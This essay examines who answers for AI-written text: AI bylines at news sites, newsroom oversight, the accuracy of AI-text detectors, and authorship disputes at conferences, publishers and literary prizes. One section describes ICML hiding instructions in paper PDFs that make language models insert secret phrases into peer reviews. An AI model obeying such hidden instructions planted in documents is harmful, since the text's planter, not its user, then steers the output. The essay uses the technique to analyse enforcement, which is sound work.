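Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that nearly all the daily reporting on the website of the business publication Quartz appeared under the name Cris Tolomia, apparently with heavy use of AI. On 8 October 2026, Tolomia published at least 52 articles on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, or about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. Waugh puts the total at around 20,000 words. Someone could read that much in a little over an hour, but could not also write it and check the facts.

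Quartz provides no biography or email address for Tolomia, so a reader who finds an error can blame Tolomia by name but has no direct way to ask about it. Waugh thinks the company is filling the website cheaply while it concentrates on newsletters, because Google and social media now send news sites far fewer readers. The articles do not name whoever made that decision.

Futurism reported in September 2026 that Brown Brothers Media, which had bought several websites, had laid off dozens of people and effectively replaced them with AI. Justin Brown of the company admitted that until May its sites had used bylines that "did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and said this was wrong. The company says its named bylines now belong to real contributors who take responsibility for their work. Other articles carry bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team", which Futurism found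 even on personal essays.

A news site can disclose that its reporters are AI-generated and still leave readers with nobody to ask for a correction. We News, a site covering Canada, labels its reporters as AI-generated. Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* reports that The Canadian Press received error messages when it tried to question them by chat, and that an email to the site's contact address bounced.

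Publishers can also put a real person's name on work they have never seen. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, complained that its website had published a story under her byline while she was on her honeymoon. The site said it had added her name in error, and changed the byline to a desk that uses AI tools. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a case that is harder to explain as a mistake. If such an article libelled somebody, the person named in the byline would face the first complaints despite having had no control over it.

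### Different penalties for similar conduct

Newspapers disagree about whether columnists may use AI to write pieces published under their own names. In August 2026 the Financial Times learned that Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense a longer draft of an opinion column. It kept the column online with a note that its code of conduct prohibits AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller, who had also used AI. Druckenmiller compared this to doing sums with a calculator. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, argued that nobody could doubt the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

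The Financial Times expects its columnists to do their own writing, while the Journal's test is whether contributors mean what they say. Gigot has a point, because readers can hold Druckenmiller to his argument whoever chose the words. But the test doesn't catch invented facts, and it favours famous people. Gigot noted that the Journal had known Druckenmiller for many years, which wouldn't be true of a new writer. The Journal also hasn't published rules on contributors' use of AI, which makes it harder for contributors to know in advance what it will accept.

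Other editors were stricter. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article that an academic had used AI to draft from 40,000 words of her own material. The Australian website Crikey took down four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT for tasks such as proofreading and sometimes finding better phrasing. Crikey's editor admitted that the site should have sent her its guidelines beforehand but hadn't.

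The penalty may also depend on how easily a publisher can drop the person responsible. In March 2026 The New York Times stopped working with a freelance reviewer after an AI tool inserted material from a Guardian review into his draft. In May it corrected an article in which its Canada bureau chief had presented an AI summary of a politician's views as a quotation, and wrote that "the reporter should have checked" what the tool returned. CJR reports that the Times soon afterwards reminded its freelancers by email not to submit AI-generated material, though a spokesperson said the message was unrelated to recent events.

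These two cases do not prove a double standard, because copying another critic's review is a different offence from failing to check a quotation, and the Times may have disciplined the bureau chief privately. But a publisher can easily drop a freelancer, and doing so lets it show that it has acted even if it doesn't change how it edits.

### Assigning responsibility before publication

Some news organisations now try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on conversations with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries, finds that some newsrooms let journalists use ChatGPT without any policy, while others have written principles, set up committees and required a person to review AI output. A few larger organisations, including the BBC and Czech Television, have appointed people to oversee their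 use of AI, much as Thompson recommended. Thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions largely by themselves and can take difficult ones to a central team. The BBC's head of responsible AI wants decisions about AI to work in a similar way.

Requiring human review achieves little if no particular person has to do it. The Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box full of AI errors in May 2025, although its procedures always required human control and approval. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* gives editors more help. The magazine asks contributors to disclose any use of generative AI to their editors, requires editors to treat the output as unvetted source material, and promises training for those responsible for decisions about AI.

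Reviewers also need time. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, asked middle managers to take on AI governance when their days were already full. Scroll, an Indian news site, responded to its editors' fatigue by limiting how much AI-assisted material it expects them to review. Few of the other measures address workload as directly. An editor who spent ten minutes on each article and took no breaks could check 48 in an eight-hour day, fewer than Tolomia published on 8 October.

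Even a careful editor will miss some problems if she reads one article at a time. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. Nobody could detect this from a single text, but it might be obvious across 10,000, so somebody has to examine the output as a whole. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, tests its chatbot every two weeks and has negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier.

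European law gives publishers another reason to assign responsibility. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees AI at Czech Television and helped draft the accompanying code of practice, doubts how well this exemption will work, because it is very easy to accept an almost finished article without opening the sources. A publisher could try to claim the exemption by making one editor responsible for hundreds of articles a week. She would then take the blame for any that proved false, even if she had never had time to read them.

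## How a detector's score becomes a verdict: screening at scientific conferences

An editor who can't read every text closely can run each one through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote it. Scientific conferences have tried this on a large scale. For 2026 meetings, one conference rejected 178 papers largely because of a detector's scores, another set traps for its reviewers instead, and a third used detectors only to choose which papers people should examine. The method affected what the accused had to prove and whether anyone would listen to them.

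### From examples to a score

Developers usually train a detector on texts whose origin they know. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had language models rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS had published years before ChatGPT existed. They trained each detector on 3,164 of the original abstracts and one machine rewrite of each, labelled so that the software learned which patterns of wording separated the two groups. A trained detector scores each new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate collection of human abstracts.

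That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human authors, so somebody has to choose how many wrongful accusations to accept.

Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a long document into windows of text, normally 250 to 350 words each. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper with 39 flagged windows out of 50 scores 78%.

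A score of 78% means that the software flagged 78% of the paper, not that there is a 78% chance the author cheated. The score also doesn't show how confident the software was. A paper whose windows all have a probability of 0.76 scores 100%, while one whose windows all have 0.74 scores zero. Each window's probability also depends on the training examples. If half of them were machine-written, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiments, the probabilities will tend to be too high for papers in which machine text is rare. Even if the flagged text is machine-written, the author may have used AI in a way the rules allow.

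### How accurate detectors are

Much of detectors' bad reputation comes from older products. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because it was inaccurate. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Many detectors of that period looked for predictable wording, which people often use when writing in a second language.

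The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on machine-written versions from four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model. An older open-source detector, trained on output from OpenAI's GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold.

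Pangram was the only detector in the study that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.005 (0.5%) and still catch nearly all the machine text. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) cites this figure to urge literary prizes to use Pangram. The researchers set 0.005 as a limit, and the rate they measured was lower. Even zero errors in 1,992 passages would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%.

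Newer tests have found similarly few false positives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, all of which the study treats as human-written. Requarth argued in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that detection was only good for studying whole populations of texts. He withdrew that claim after consulting independent computer scientists, though he still doubts that the companies' error rates hold in real use.

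Even with these low false positive rates, Pangram can miss a large share of machine text. When Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors after reading five passages by each, Pangram missed 25% of the resulting scientific texts. Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer. When they trained their own detectors only on Meta's earlier models, the detectors caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. New models can use different vocabulary, so a detector that worked well last year can fail on them. An author's chance of getting caught therefore depends partly on which model she used.

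An organisation might run several detectors and act if any of them flags a text. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors, each trained on a different model and each with a false positive rate of about 1%. Together they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, because they made different mistakes.

### Edited text and non-native writers

Most of these tests compare text that a person wrote alone with text that a model produced. Many conferences also allow something in between, such as using AI to correct grammar. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the human-written peer reviews, but classed about 3% of them as fully AI-generated after a language model had polished them. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 5.5% depending on the model.

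For these polished reviews, the researchers had told the models to preserve the content and had discarded any version that was much longer. When the instructions were looser, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram classed around 20% of such reviews as AI. A reviewer who only wanted help with her English could therefore break the rules by accident and be flagged for it.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a far higher rate. Pangram flagged none of its abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after a light AI edit. The two results differ so much that neither can be used as a general error rate for edited text. They probably depend on how much of the text the model changed and on how the researchers treated partly machine-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate on essays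 written before ChatGPT was very low, but much higher if the researchers counted its "mixed" label as AI use.

The evidence on non-native writers is less settled. The Chicago and Epoch AI tests sorted their human texts by genre, not by the writer's first language, so they don't show whether the bias that Liang and colleagues found has disappeared. PNAS abstracts have also been edited, which removes much of what makes second-language writing distinctive. Even if Pangram treats unaided writing by non-native speakers fairly, they have more reason than others to polish their English with AI, and the detector makes more mistakes on polished text.

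### How many of the accused are innocent

The chance that a flagged author is innocent depends on how common machine-written texts are, as well as on the detector's false positive rate. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, an essay by the organiser of a romance book community, interprets Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000 as meaning that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human-written. The rate actually means that Pangram flags one in every 10,000 human-written texts.

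Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged texts that people wrote:

(1 − m) × f / [(1 − m) × f + m × d]

In an invented example, a conference screens 5,000 texts, of which 1% are machine-written. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags about 48 of the 50 machine-written texts and about 25 of the 4,950 human-written ones, so roughly a third of the people accused are innocent.

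That share falls quickly as machine text becomes more common:

| Machine-written share | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 25 | 34% |
| 10% | 475 | 23 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 1,425 | 18 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2,375 | 13 | 0.5% |

The number of innocent people accused falls from 25 to 13, much less than the share does. Each innocent author still has a 0.5% chance of being accused, however many others cheated.

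Allowing authors to edit with AI can increase the number of false accusations. Suppose 30% of the texts are machine-written and half the remaining authors polished theirs with AI, as the rules allow. If the detector flags 3% of the polished texts, it accuses about 61 innocent authors instead of 18, and their share of the accused rises from 1.2% to about 4%. A conference that forbids AI writing but permits AI editing therefore needs to know the false positive rate for everyone who followed its rules, including those who edited with AI.

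### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, has a Position Paper Track that publishes papers arguing for a view. In 2026 the track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and declare how they had used AI.

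*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the track chairs ran the 969 submissions through the detector Pangram, and 273 of them, or 28.2%, scored 100%. This surprised the chairs, so they tested the detector before acting.

They began with papers from FAccT, a conference that publishes work in a similar style. Pangram scored all 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, below 50%. This is good evidence that it does not simply mistake academic argument for machine writing, though the result is also consistent with a true false positive rate of nearly 2%.

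The chairs also worried that one machine-written sentence might cause Pangram to flag a whole 300-word window. They tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten papers generated by ChatGPT. All ten scored 100% with the normal windows, but the average fell to 91% with 100-word windows and about 62% with 50-word windows, so the smallest windows missed a lot of machine text. The chairs chose 100 words, which reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

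Finally, the chairs took ten passages from the 2022 papers and had a model edit, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. Ten passages are too few to measure a small error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of polished passages, as in Saha and colleagues' study, a test of ten would find no errors about three-quarters of the time.

The chairs then applied these rules:

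| Pangram score | Additional evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the author supplied evidence | 123 |

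The first three groups make up the 178 desk rejections, meaning papers the organisers rejected before peer review. About 123 papers scored at least 90%, so the second group presumably includes some of them. The chairs wrote that the 178 rejections were "not subject to appeal under standard circumstances".

### The case against the rejections

No one knows how many of the 178 papers a language model wrote. The chairs had human-written papers from 2022 and machine-written papers they had generated themselves, but no 2026 position papers whose authorship they had verified. They could estimate how Pangram performs on texts like these, but could not measure how often it was wrong about the papers they rejected.

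The rule for declarations is harder to defend. Suppose two authors submit papers that each score 60%. One says that she used AI for copy-editing, and the chairs take no action under the rules. The other says she used none, and the chairs reject her paper with no appeal. If the second author is telling the truth, her paper was rejected because she answered honestly. The rule makes sense if the score is right, because someone who used AI for half a paper and denied it has made a false declaration. But the score is then the only reason to disbelieve the declaration, so the chairs should not count the score and the supposedly false declaration as separate pieces of evidence.

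A second high score for the same author may add much less evidence than it seems to. Saha and colleagues concluded that their 3% error rate need not cast doubt on the NeurIPS rejections. That rate applies roughly to a single window, and if errors in different windows were independent, a polished paper would almost never have more than half its windows wrongly flagged. But an author's style runs through her whole paper and may cause the same error repeatedly. If it does, it will probably cause the same error in her next paper too.

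Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 PNAS abstracts, so it appears to rarely flag people who write without AI. We know less about how often it flags authors who polish every paragraph with the same model.

The 123 authors who could appeal had until 15 June to send a version history of their paper. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, a version from just after the most substantial AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. An author who writes in a program that keeps no history would struggle to provide these versions, and one who never used AI has no "pre-AI" version. The published policy had told authors to declare their AI use but had not told them to keep drafts.

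### The chairs' reasons

The chairs argued that readers of a visibly machine-written paper can't tell whether its authors verified every line or merely submitted what the model produced. Reviewers then have to do the checking, so the author saves time by giving them more work. There were so many apparent violations that the chairs did not think they could rely on authors' declarations. They put the burden of proof on authors who had used AI extensively because they thought it wrong to make the research community distinguish careful users from careless ones.

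This is a reasonable argument about people who did use AI extensively. It is a weaker reason to refuse an appeal to someone who says she didn't, because the appeal would settle whether she did.

The chairs were probably right about most of the papers. They chose smaller windows that lowered the scores, and machine text seems to have been common in the track, which makes a false accusation less likely for any given flagged paper. They also did better than many organisations on the four tests set out at the start, because they signed their names, published their thresholds and explained their reasoning. But 178 groups of authors had no ordinary way to reach someone who would reconsider the result. A different kind of rejection had been handled more cautiously in the same track a year earlier, when NeurIPS said it had considered each desk-rejected paper in two independent passes and might set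 up a public appeals process.

A rejected author may also be unable to check her paper's score later by running it through the same software. Nakajima and Mizuno report that on 30 September 2026 Pangram retired the version NeurIPS had used.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

Reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning worked under one of two policies on language models, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Policy A banned the models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The conference assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. It did not use a general detector to enforce the ban.

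The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who pasted the PDF into a chatbot and copied out the answer would probably submit both phrases without knowing what they meant. In tests, most models included both phrases more than 80% of the time.

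The phrases exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden instruction. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review by anyone under Policy A. By contrast, Saha and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate could produce 75 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews.

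ICML then desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each paper had a "reciprocal reviewer", someone designated to review other submissions, and the conference rejected the paper if that person broke Policy A. In the original announcement, Agarwal and colleagues linked the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but they later corrected this to 398, some of whom were attached to more than one paper. The other 108 had also submitted flagged reviews but were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

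The method catches only careless users, since a reviewer can remove the hidden text or rewrite the answer. The phrases show that a model helped with the review but not how much, though Policy A banned any use. The punishment also fell on co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the review. Agarwal and colleagues describe no appeals process, though they thank the reviewers who wrote to admit what they had done.

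NeurIPS adopted a similar trap for its reviewers in 2026, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). The hidden text told models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper". The reviewer Sara Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS used the same ordinary phrases in every paper, a match would be much weaker evidence than a match with ICML's random pairs, because a human reviewer could easily write those phrases. The organising committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the details without making the method less effective.

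The trap also misled a reviewer who had done nothing wrong. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text after converting a PDF to a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate their reviews and rejected the paper, but reversed his decision after finding a similar prompt in another submission. Auer objects to treating reviewers as suspects, and Atito thinks they get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that the method works, and the 795 reviews are strong evidence for that.

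### How ICLR used detectors to choose papers for checking

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave detectors a smaller role. Its 2026 rules allowed authors to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the results. After complaints about machine-written submissions, ICLR said it would use detectors to find papers that might contain a lot of undisclosed AI text and pass them to the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers. The conference would act only if an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

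If a chair says that a reference doesn't exist, the author can answer by producing it, but she can't do much about a claim that her sentences resemble a language model's. The rule also targets the harm that careless AI use does to readers, and it catches an author who invented the references herself.

But the detector still influences who gets into trouble. An area chair who knows that software has flagged a paper may search it more thoroughly, and may treat a mistake as proof of misconduct when she would have excused it in another paper. Invented references may go unnoticed in papers that the detector missed. ICLR could measure how much a flag affects the chairs' judgement by mixing unflagged papers into the batch without telling the chairs which papers were flagged.

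### Evidence, checks, reasons and appeals

| | NeurIPS position papers | ICML reviews | ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Share of windows flagged, sometimes with declarations or other submissions | Two secret phrases in the review | Concrete faults, such as invented references |
| Human check | Chairs tested the detector and set the rules | A person inspected every flagged review | An area chair had to find the fault |
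| Reasons given | Published tests and thresholds | Published method and error rate | Published standard of evidence |
| Appeal | None normally for 178 papers; 123 could send evidence | None described | None described |

ICML had the best evidence, partly because its rule was easier to enforce. Its reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all, so the organisers did not have to decide whether a review was "substantially" human. Saha and colleagues argue that detectors can't currently enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing, because they can't reliably separate permitted from forbidden use. Jabarian and Imas make a similar point about grammar correction. A total ban avoids that difficulty, but it deprives non-native speakers of useful help. Many people could also break it undetected, since Pangram classed about three-quarters of polished reviews as human.

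A conference can't use ICML's method to screen submitted papers, because authors write them before the organisers have a document to hide an instruction in. It can copy ICLR's rule that a person must find evidence besides the score, or it can offer everyone an appeal. If each appeal took half an hour, hearing all 178 at NeurIPS would have taken 89 hours, or about 18 hours for each of the five chairs and assistant chairs, which is a real burden in the middle of a reviewing season. Telling authors before the deadline to keep their drafts would have made the appeals quicker to judge and given honest authors a better chance of winning them.

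## How fear for reputation decides cases: publishers and literary prizes

The organisers of scientific conferences could decide whether to use a detector, but publishers and literary prizes have often learned of a detector's score from a journalist or a stranger on social media, after praising the book in public. Several cases in 2026 followed a similar pattern. Someone accused an author of using AI, an outsider published a score from Pangram, and the publisher or prize had to respond within days. The author then had to prove that no machine had written the text.

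An institution in that position may want to find out who wrote the book, but it also wants the scandal to end. It can drop the author or stand firmly behind her, and it can do either without establishing what happened.

### Hachette cancels a horror novel

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel "Shy Girl" in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, acquired it, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition. In March 2026 The New York Times reported claims that AI had written much of the book. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, Pangram's founder, Max Spero, had run a test that rated 78% of the book as machine-written. The Times also used several detection tools and found patterns such as gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the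 British one.

Ballard said that she had not used AI, but that someone who edited the book for her had. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the Times. If that is true, the public was wrong about Ballard, even though the detector may have been right about the text. A detector's score could not show who had used the software or whether Ballard knew.

Hachette said at the time that it "remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. The statement could apply to any book and contained no finding that Ballard could dispute.

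### The Commonwealth prize and the chatbot

In May the British literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, ran the Caribbean winner through the AI detector Pangram "off a hunch", as The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports. He told his followers on 18 May that Pangram had classed the whole story as machine-written. Other readers tested the remaining winners, and Pangram flagged two more.

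The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, replied that it had to operate on "the principle of trust" until there was a reliable way to detect AI. All entrants had declared that the work was their own. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Granta gave the story to the chatbot Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Sigrid Rausing, Granta's publisher, said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism, and that "perhaps we never will know".

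A chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than Pangram's score, because researchers have at least tested Pangram on texts of known origin. Taken literally, Claude's answer also did not rule out the author's innocence. Jamir Nazir, the author, is a business consultant in Trinidad. He said that chronic illness prevents him from typing at a desk, so he dictates his stories to speech-to-text software and edits them lightly.

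The foundation then spent about a month investigating. The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) reports that the foundation questioned all the regional winners about how they had worked, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, and consulted the judges. It considered using AI detectors but decided they could not provide conclusive evidence on their own. In June it announced that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Granta had ended its 14-year partnership with the prize two days earlier, citing its "editorial integrity". On 1 July the foundation named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

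### An agency that ran no detector

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian graduate student in Texas, had not yet published a novel when 14 publishers bid for his thriller "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body". Minotaur, part of Macmillan, agreed to pay more than $2 million for two books. At the end of July his agents at Europa Content withdrew the novel because they could not verify that he had written all of it.

In *AI Accusations and Book Publishing*, Schmidt quotes the agent Marc Gerald's explanation to The Bookseller. An editor had raised concerns while publishers were considering the manuscript, and the agents went through it with Falade "in extreme detail" and carried on. They did not use a detector because they had not found the technology reliable. Gerald said that after another meeting on 29 July, "aspects of [the author's] story changed", and the agency broke with Falade because "we need to have total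 faith". The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch ran the manuscript through Pangram and got a score of 97%.

Falade says he is innocent. He complained that nobody asked for his side when the rumours spread and that his deals disappeared within hours, and he said anyone could check the metadata in his files. According to Reporter.gr's *Συγγραφέας κινδυνεύει να χάσει συμφωνία $2 εκατ*, he told The Wall Street Journal that he had used AI only for research, such as finding out which chemical would dissolve a body. He said he had run the model on his own device, where it kept no extensive history, because he thought such questions might look suspicious. This is a plausible precaution for a crime writer, but it means he may have no record of what he asked.

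A change in an author's story can be good evidence of dishonesty, but it can also mean that a frightened person remembered something late. Nobody outside the agency can judge which without knowing what changed, and Macmillan said only that the agent had withdrawn the book. The agents told publishers that the case raised many questions about authorship, but that those were "questions for another day."

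### The Goncourt removes a bestseller

Thélyson Orélien's first novel, "C'était ça ou mourir" ("It Was That or Die"), is about a Haitian who migrates to Canada. On 21 September it won a prize from the French retailer Fnac. Within hours an anonymous account on X published scores from the AI detector Pangram suggesting that AI had written most of the book. The account belonged to Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for the newspaper Le Figaro.

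The novel was also on the first list for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. On 23 September Philippe Claudel, president of the Académie Goncourt, urged caution and said the academy would act if "irrefutable proof" appeared. It removed the novel two days later. Bouhadjera (2026), in *Le prix Goncourt exclut le roman de Thélyson Orélien*, reports that the academy gave two reasons: researchers and journalists who had analysed the book agreed that it was "in all likelihood" largely the work of AI, and journalists and other readers had found plagiarism in Orélien's older writing. The academy said it would make no further comment, but Claudel later defended the decision on the radio, saying "Everything converged, whatever the detectors" (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026).

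Several people running the same text through Pangram have only one piece of evidence, though agreement between different detectors is some evidence. "In all likelihood" is also a much lower standard than the irrefutable proof Claudel had asked for.

The plagiarism was much easier to prove than the AI allegations. One of Orélien's 2015 poems reproduced images and phrases, in the same order, from a French translation of the Cuban poet Dulce María Loynaz. Anyone could compare the two texts, and Orélien later admitted plagiarism in his earlier work. A book fair in Quebec cancelled his appearances over the plagiarism and said the AI allegations had played no part. The academy gave both reasons together, so it never had to say whether either was enough on its own.

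The academy had also singled out one book. ActuaLitté's *Thélyson Orélien exclu du Goncourt* argued that if the academy relied on a detector, it should apply the same test to the other 15 novels. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the second list had been run through Pangram by 6 October.

Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, moved more slowly. On 14 October it still said it couldn't decide whether the allegations were true. It collected the working versions of the novel and commissioned an outside analysis, which found "traces of AI tags" in the metadata of some files. On 21 October it dropped him and said it would not reprint the book. Bouhadjera (2026) adds in *IA et Thélyson Orélien* that Orélien lost a contract for another novel.

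This was better evidence than the Goncourt had, because it came from the files in which Orélien wrote the book. But Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* (2026) points out that such a trace can't show whether a tool corrected a passage, looked something up or wrote the text. Boréal did not name the analyst or describe the tags. Orélien had admitted using AI occasionally for research but denied that it wrote a single sentence. The tags contradict a claim never to have used AI, but not necessarily that narrower claim. Boréal, which treated trust as the fundamental question, conceded that it did not know how much AI had contributed and probably never would, according to PressAfrik's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*.

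### Two prizes uphold their awards

In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Vauhini Vara then reported in The Atlantic that Pangram classed everything in the story as machine-written except lines quoted from another author's poem.

The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. They also hired an independent digital forensic investigator to examine the metadata in Kundizeza's drafts. Fleming (2026) reports in *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* that the organisers concluded a human wrote the story. On 11 November they confirmed the award and declared the matter closed.

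David Silva Rojas, a Peruvian lawyer and researcher, faced a similar accusation in Spain. His short novel "Donde el agua trabaja" ("Where the Water Works") had won €20,000 from the Mexican publisher Almadía and a Spanish foundation. On 23 October, the day he was due to present it in Madrid, El País reported that Pangram classed 99% of the text as machine-written.

El País tested the entire novel, about 26,000 words, according to Infobae's *Una novela premiada con 20.000 euros resultó estar escrita en un 99%* (2026). It also tested an interview from September, in which Pangram flagged 97% of Silva Rojas's answers and none of the journalist's own text. Xataka's *Según Pangram, 'Donde el agua trabaja' de David Silva Rojas es IA* reports that, as a check, the newspaper had run 56 books from 2019 and 2020 through Pangram, which flagged none of them. But El País first contacted the publisher, Almadía,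 early on the morning it published the story, and Almadía asked for time to speak to its author.

Almadía suspended Silva Rojas's tour and opened a review. It examined his materials, consulted technologists, lawyers and forensic linguists, and upheld the award on 6 November. El Español's *La editorial Almadía concluye que la obra ganadora de su premio* (2026) reports that he had offered a writing diary and earlier versions of the novel. Almadía said a detector's results were not enough to prove how someone wrote a book, and suggested that El País apologise. El País replied that nobody had supplied any proof, according to La Nación's *Tras la revisión, la editorial mexicana, la fundación española y el jurado* (2026), which also notes that Almadía did not identify its experts.

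Pangram seldom flags unaided human writing, so the detectors may well have been right in some of these cases. Readers and competitors are entitled to know who wrote a book. Almadía's rules banned AI, so if a machine wrote the winner, the €20,000 should have gone to one of the 2,203 other manuscripts.

### Whether success protects a book

Simon & Schuster refused to rely on an AI detector to judge "Daggermouth", a self-published romance by H. M. Wolfe that was already topping bestseller lists when the publisher bought the rights. Researchers at Stony Brook University tested more than 14,000 e-books with the detector Pangram, which classed about 60% of "Daggermouth" as machine-written, according to ČT24. Their paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. Wolfe denied the charge, and a spokesperson for the publisher objected to drawing conclusions from tools "that have been shown to produce false positives".

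Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led the research, offered The Wall Street Journal a simpler explanation. Since the book was already such a success, he asked, "Why would Simon & Schuster drop it?" He is probably right that sales make cancelling harder, because a publisher that cancels a bestseller gives up reliable income to avoid a scandal that may not happen.

The other cases fit his explanation badly. "Shy Girl" had also found its readers online before Hachette bought it. Orélien's novel had sold about 35,000 copies, according to KultureGeek's *Goncourt 2026* (2026), but Boréal still stopped reprinting it. Europa Content gave up about $300,000, assuming the usual 15% commission on a $2 million deal. But an agency sells to the same publishers every year and may reasonably fear losing their confidence more than losing one commission.

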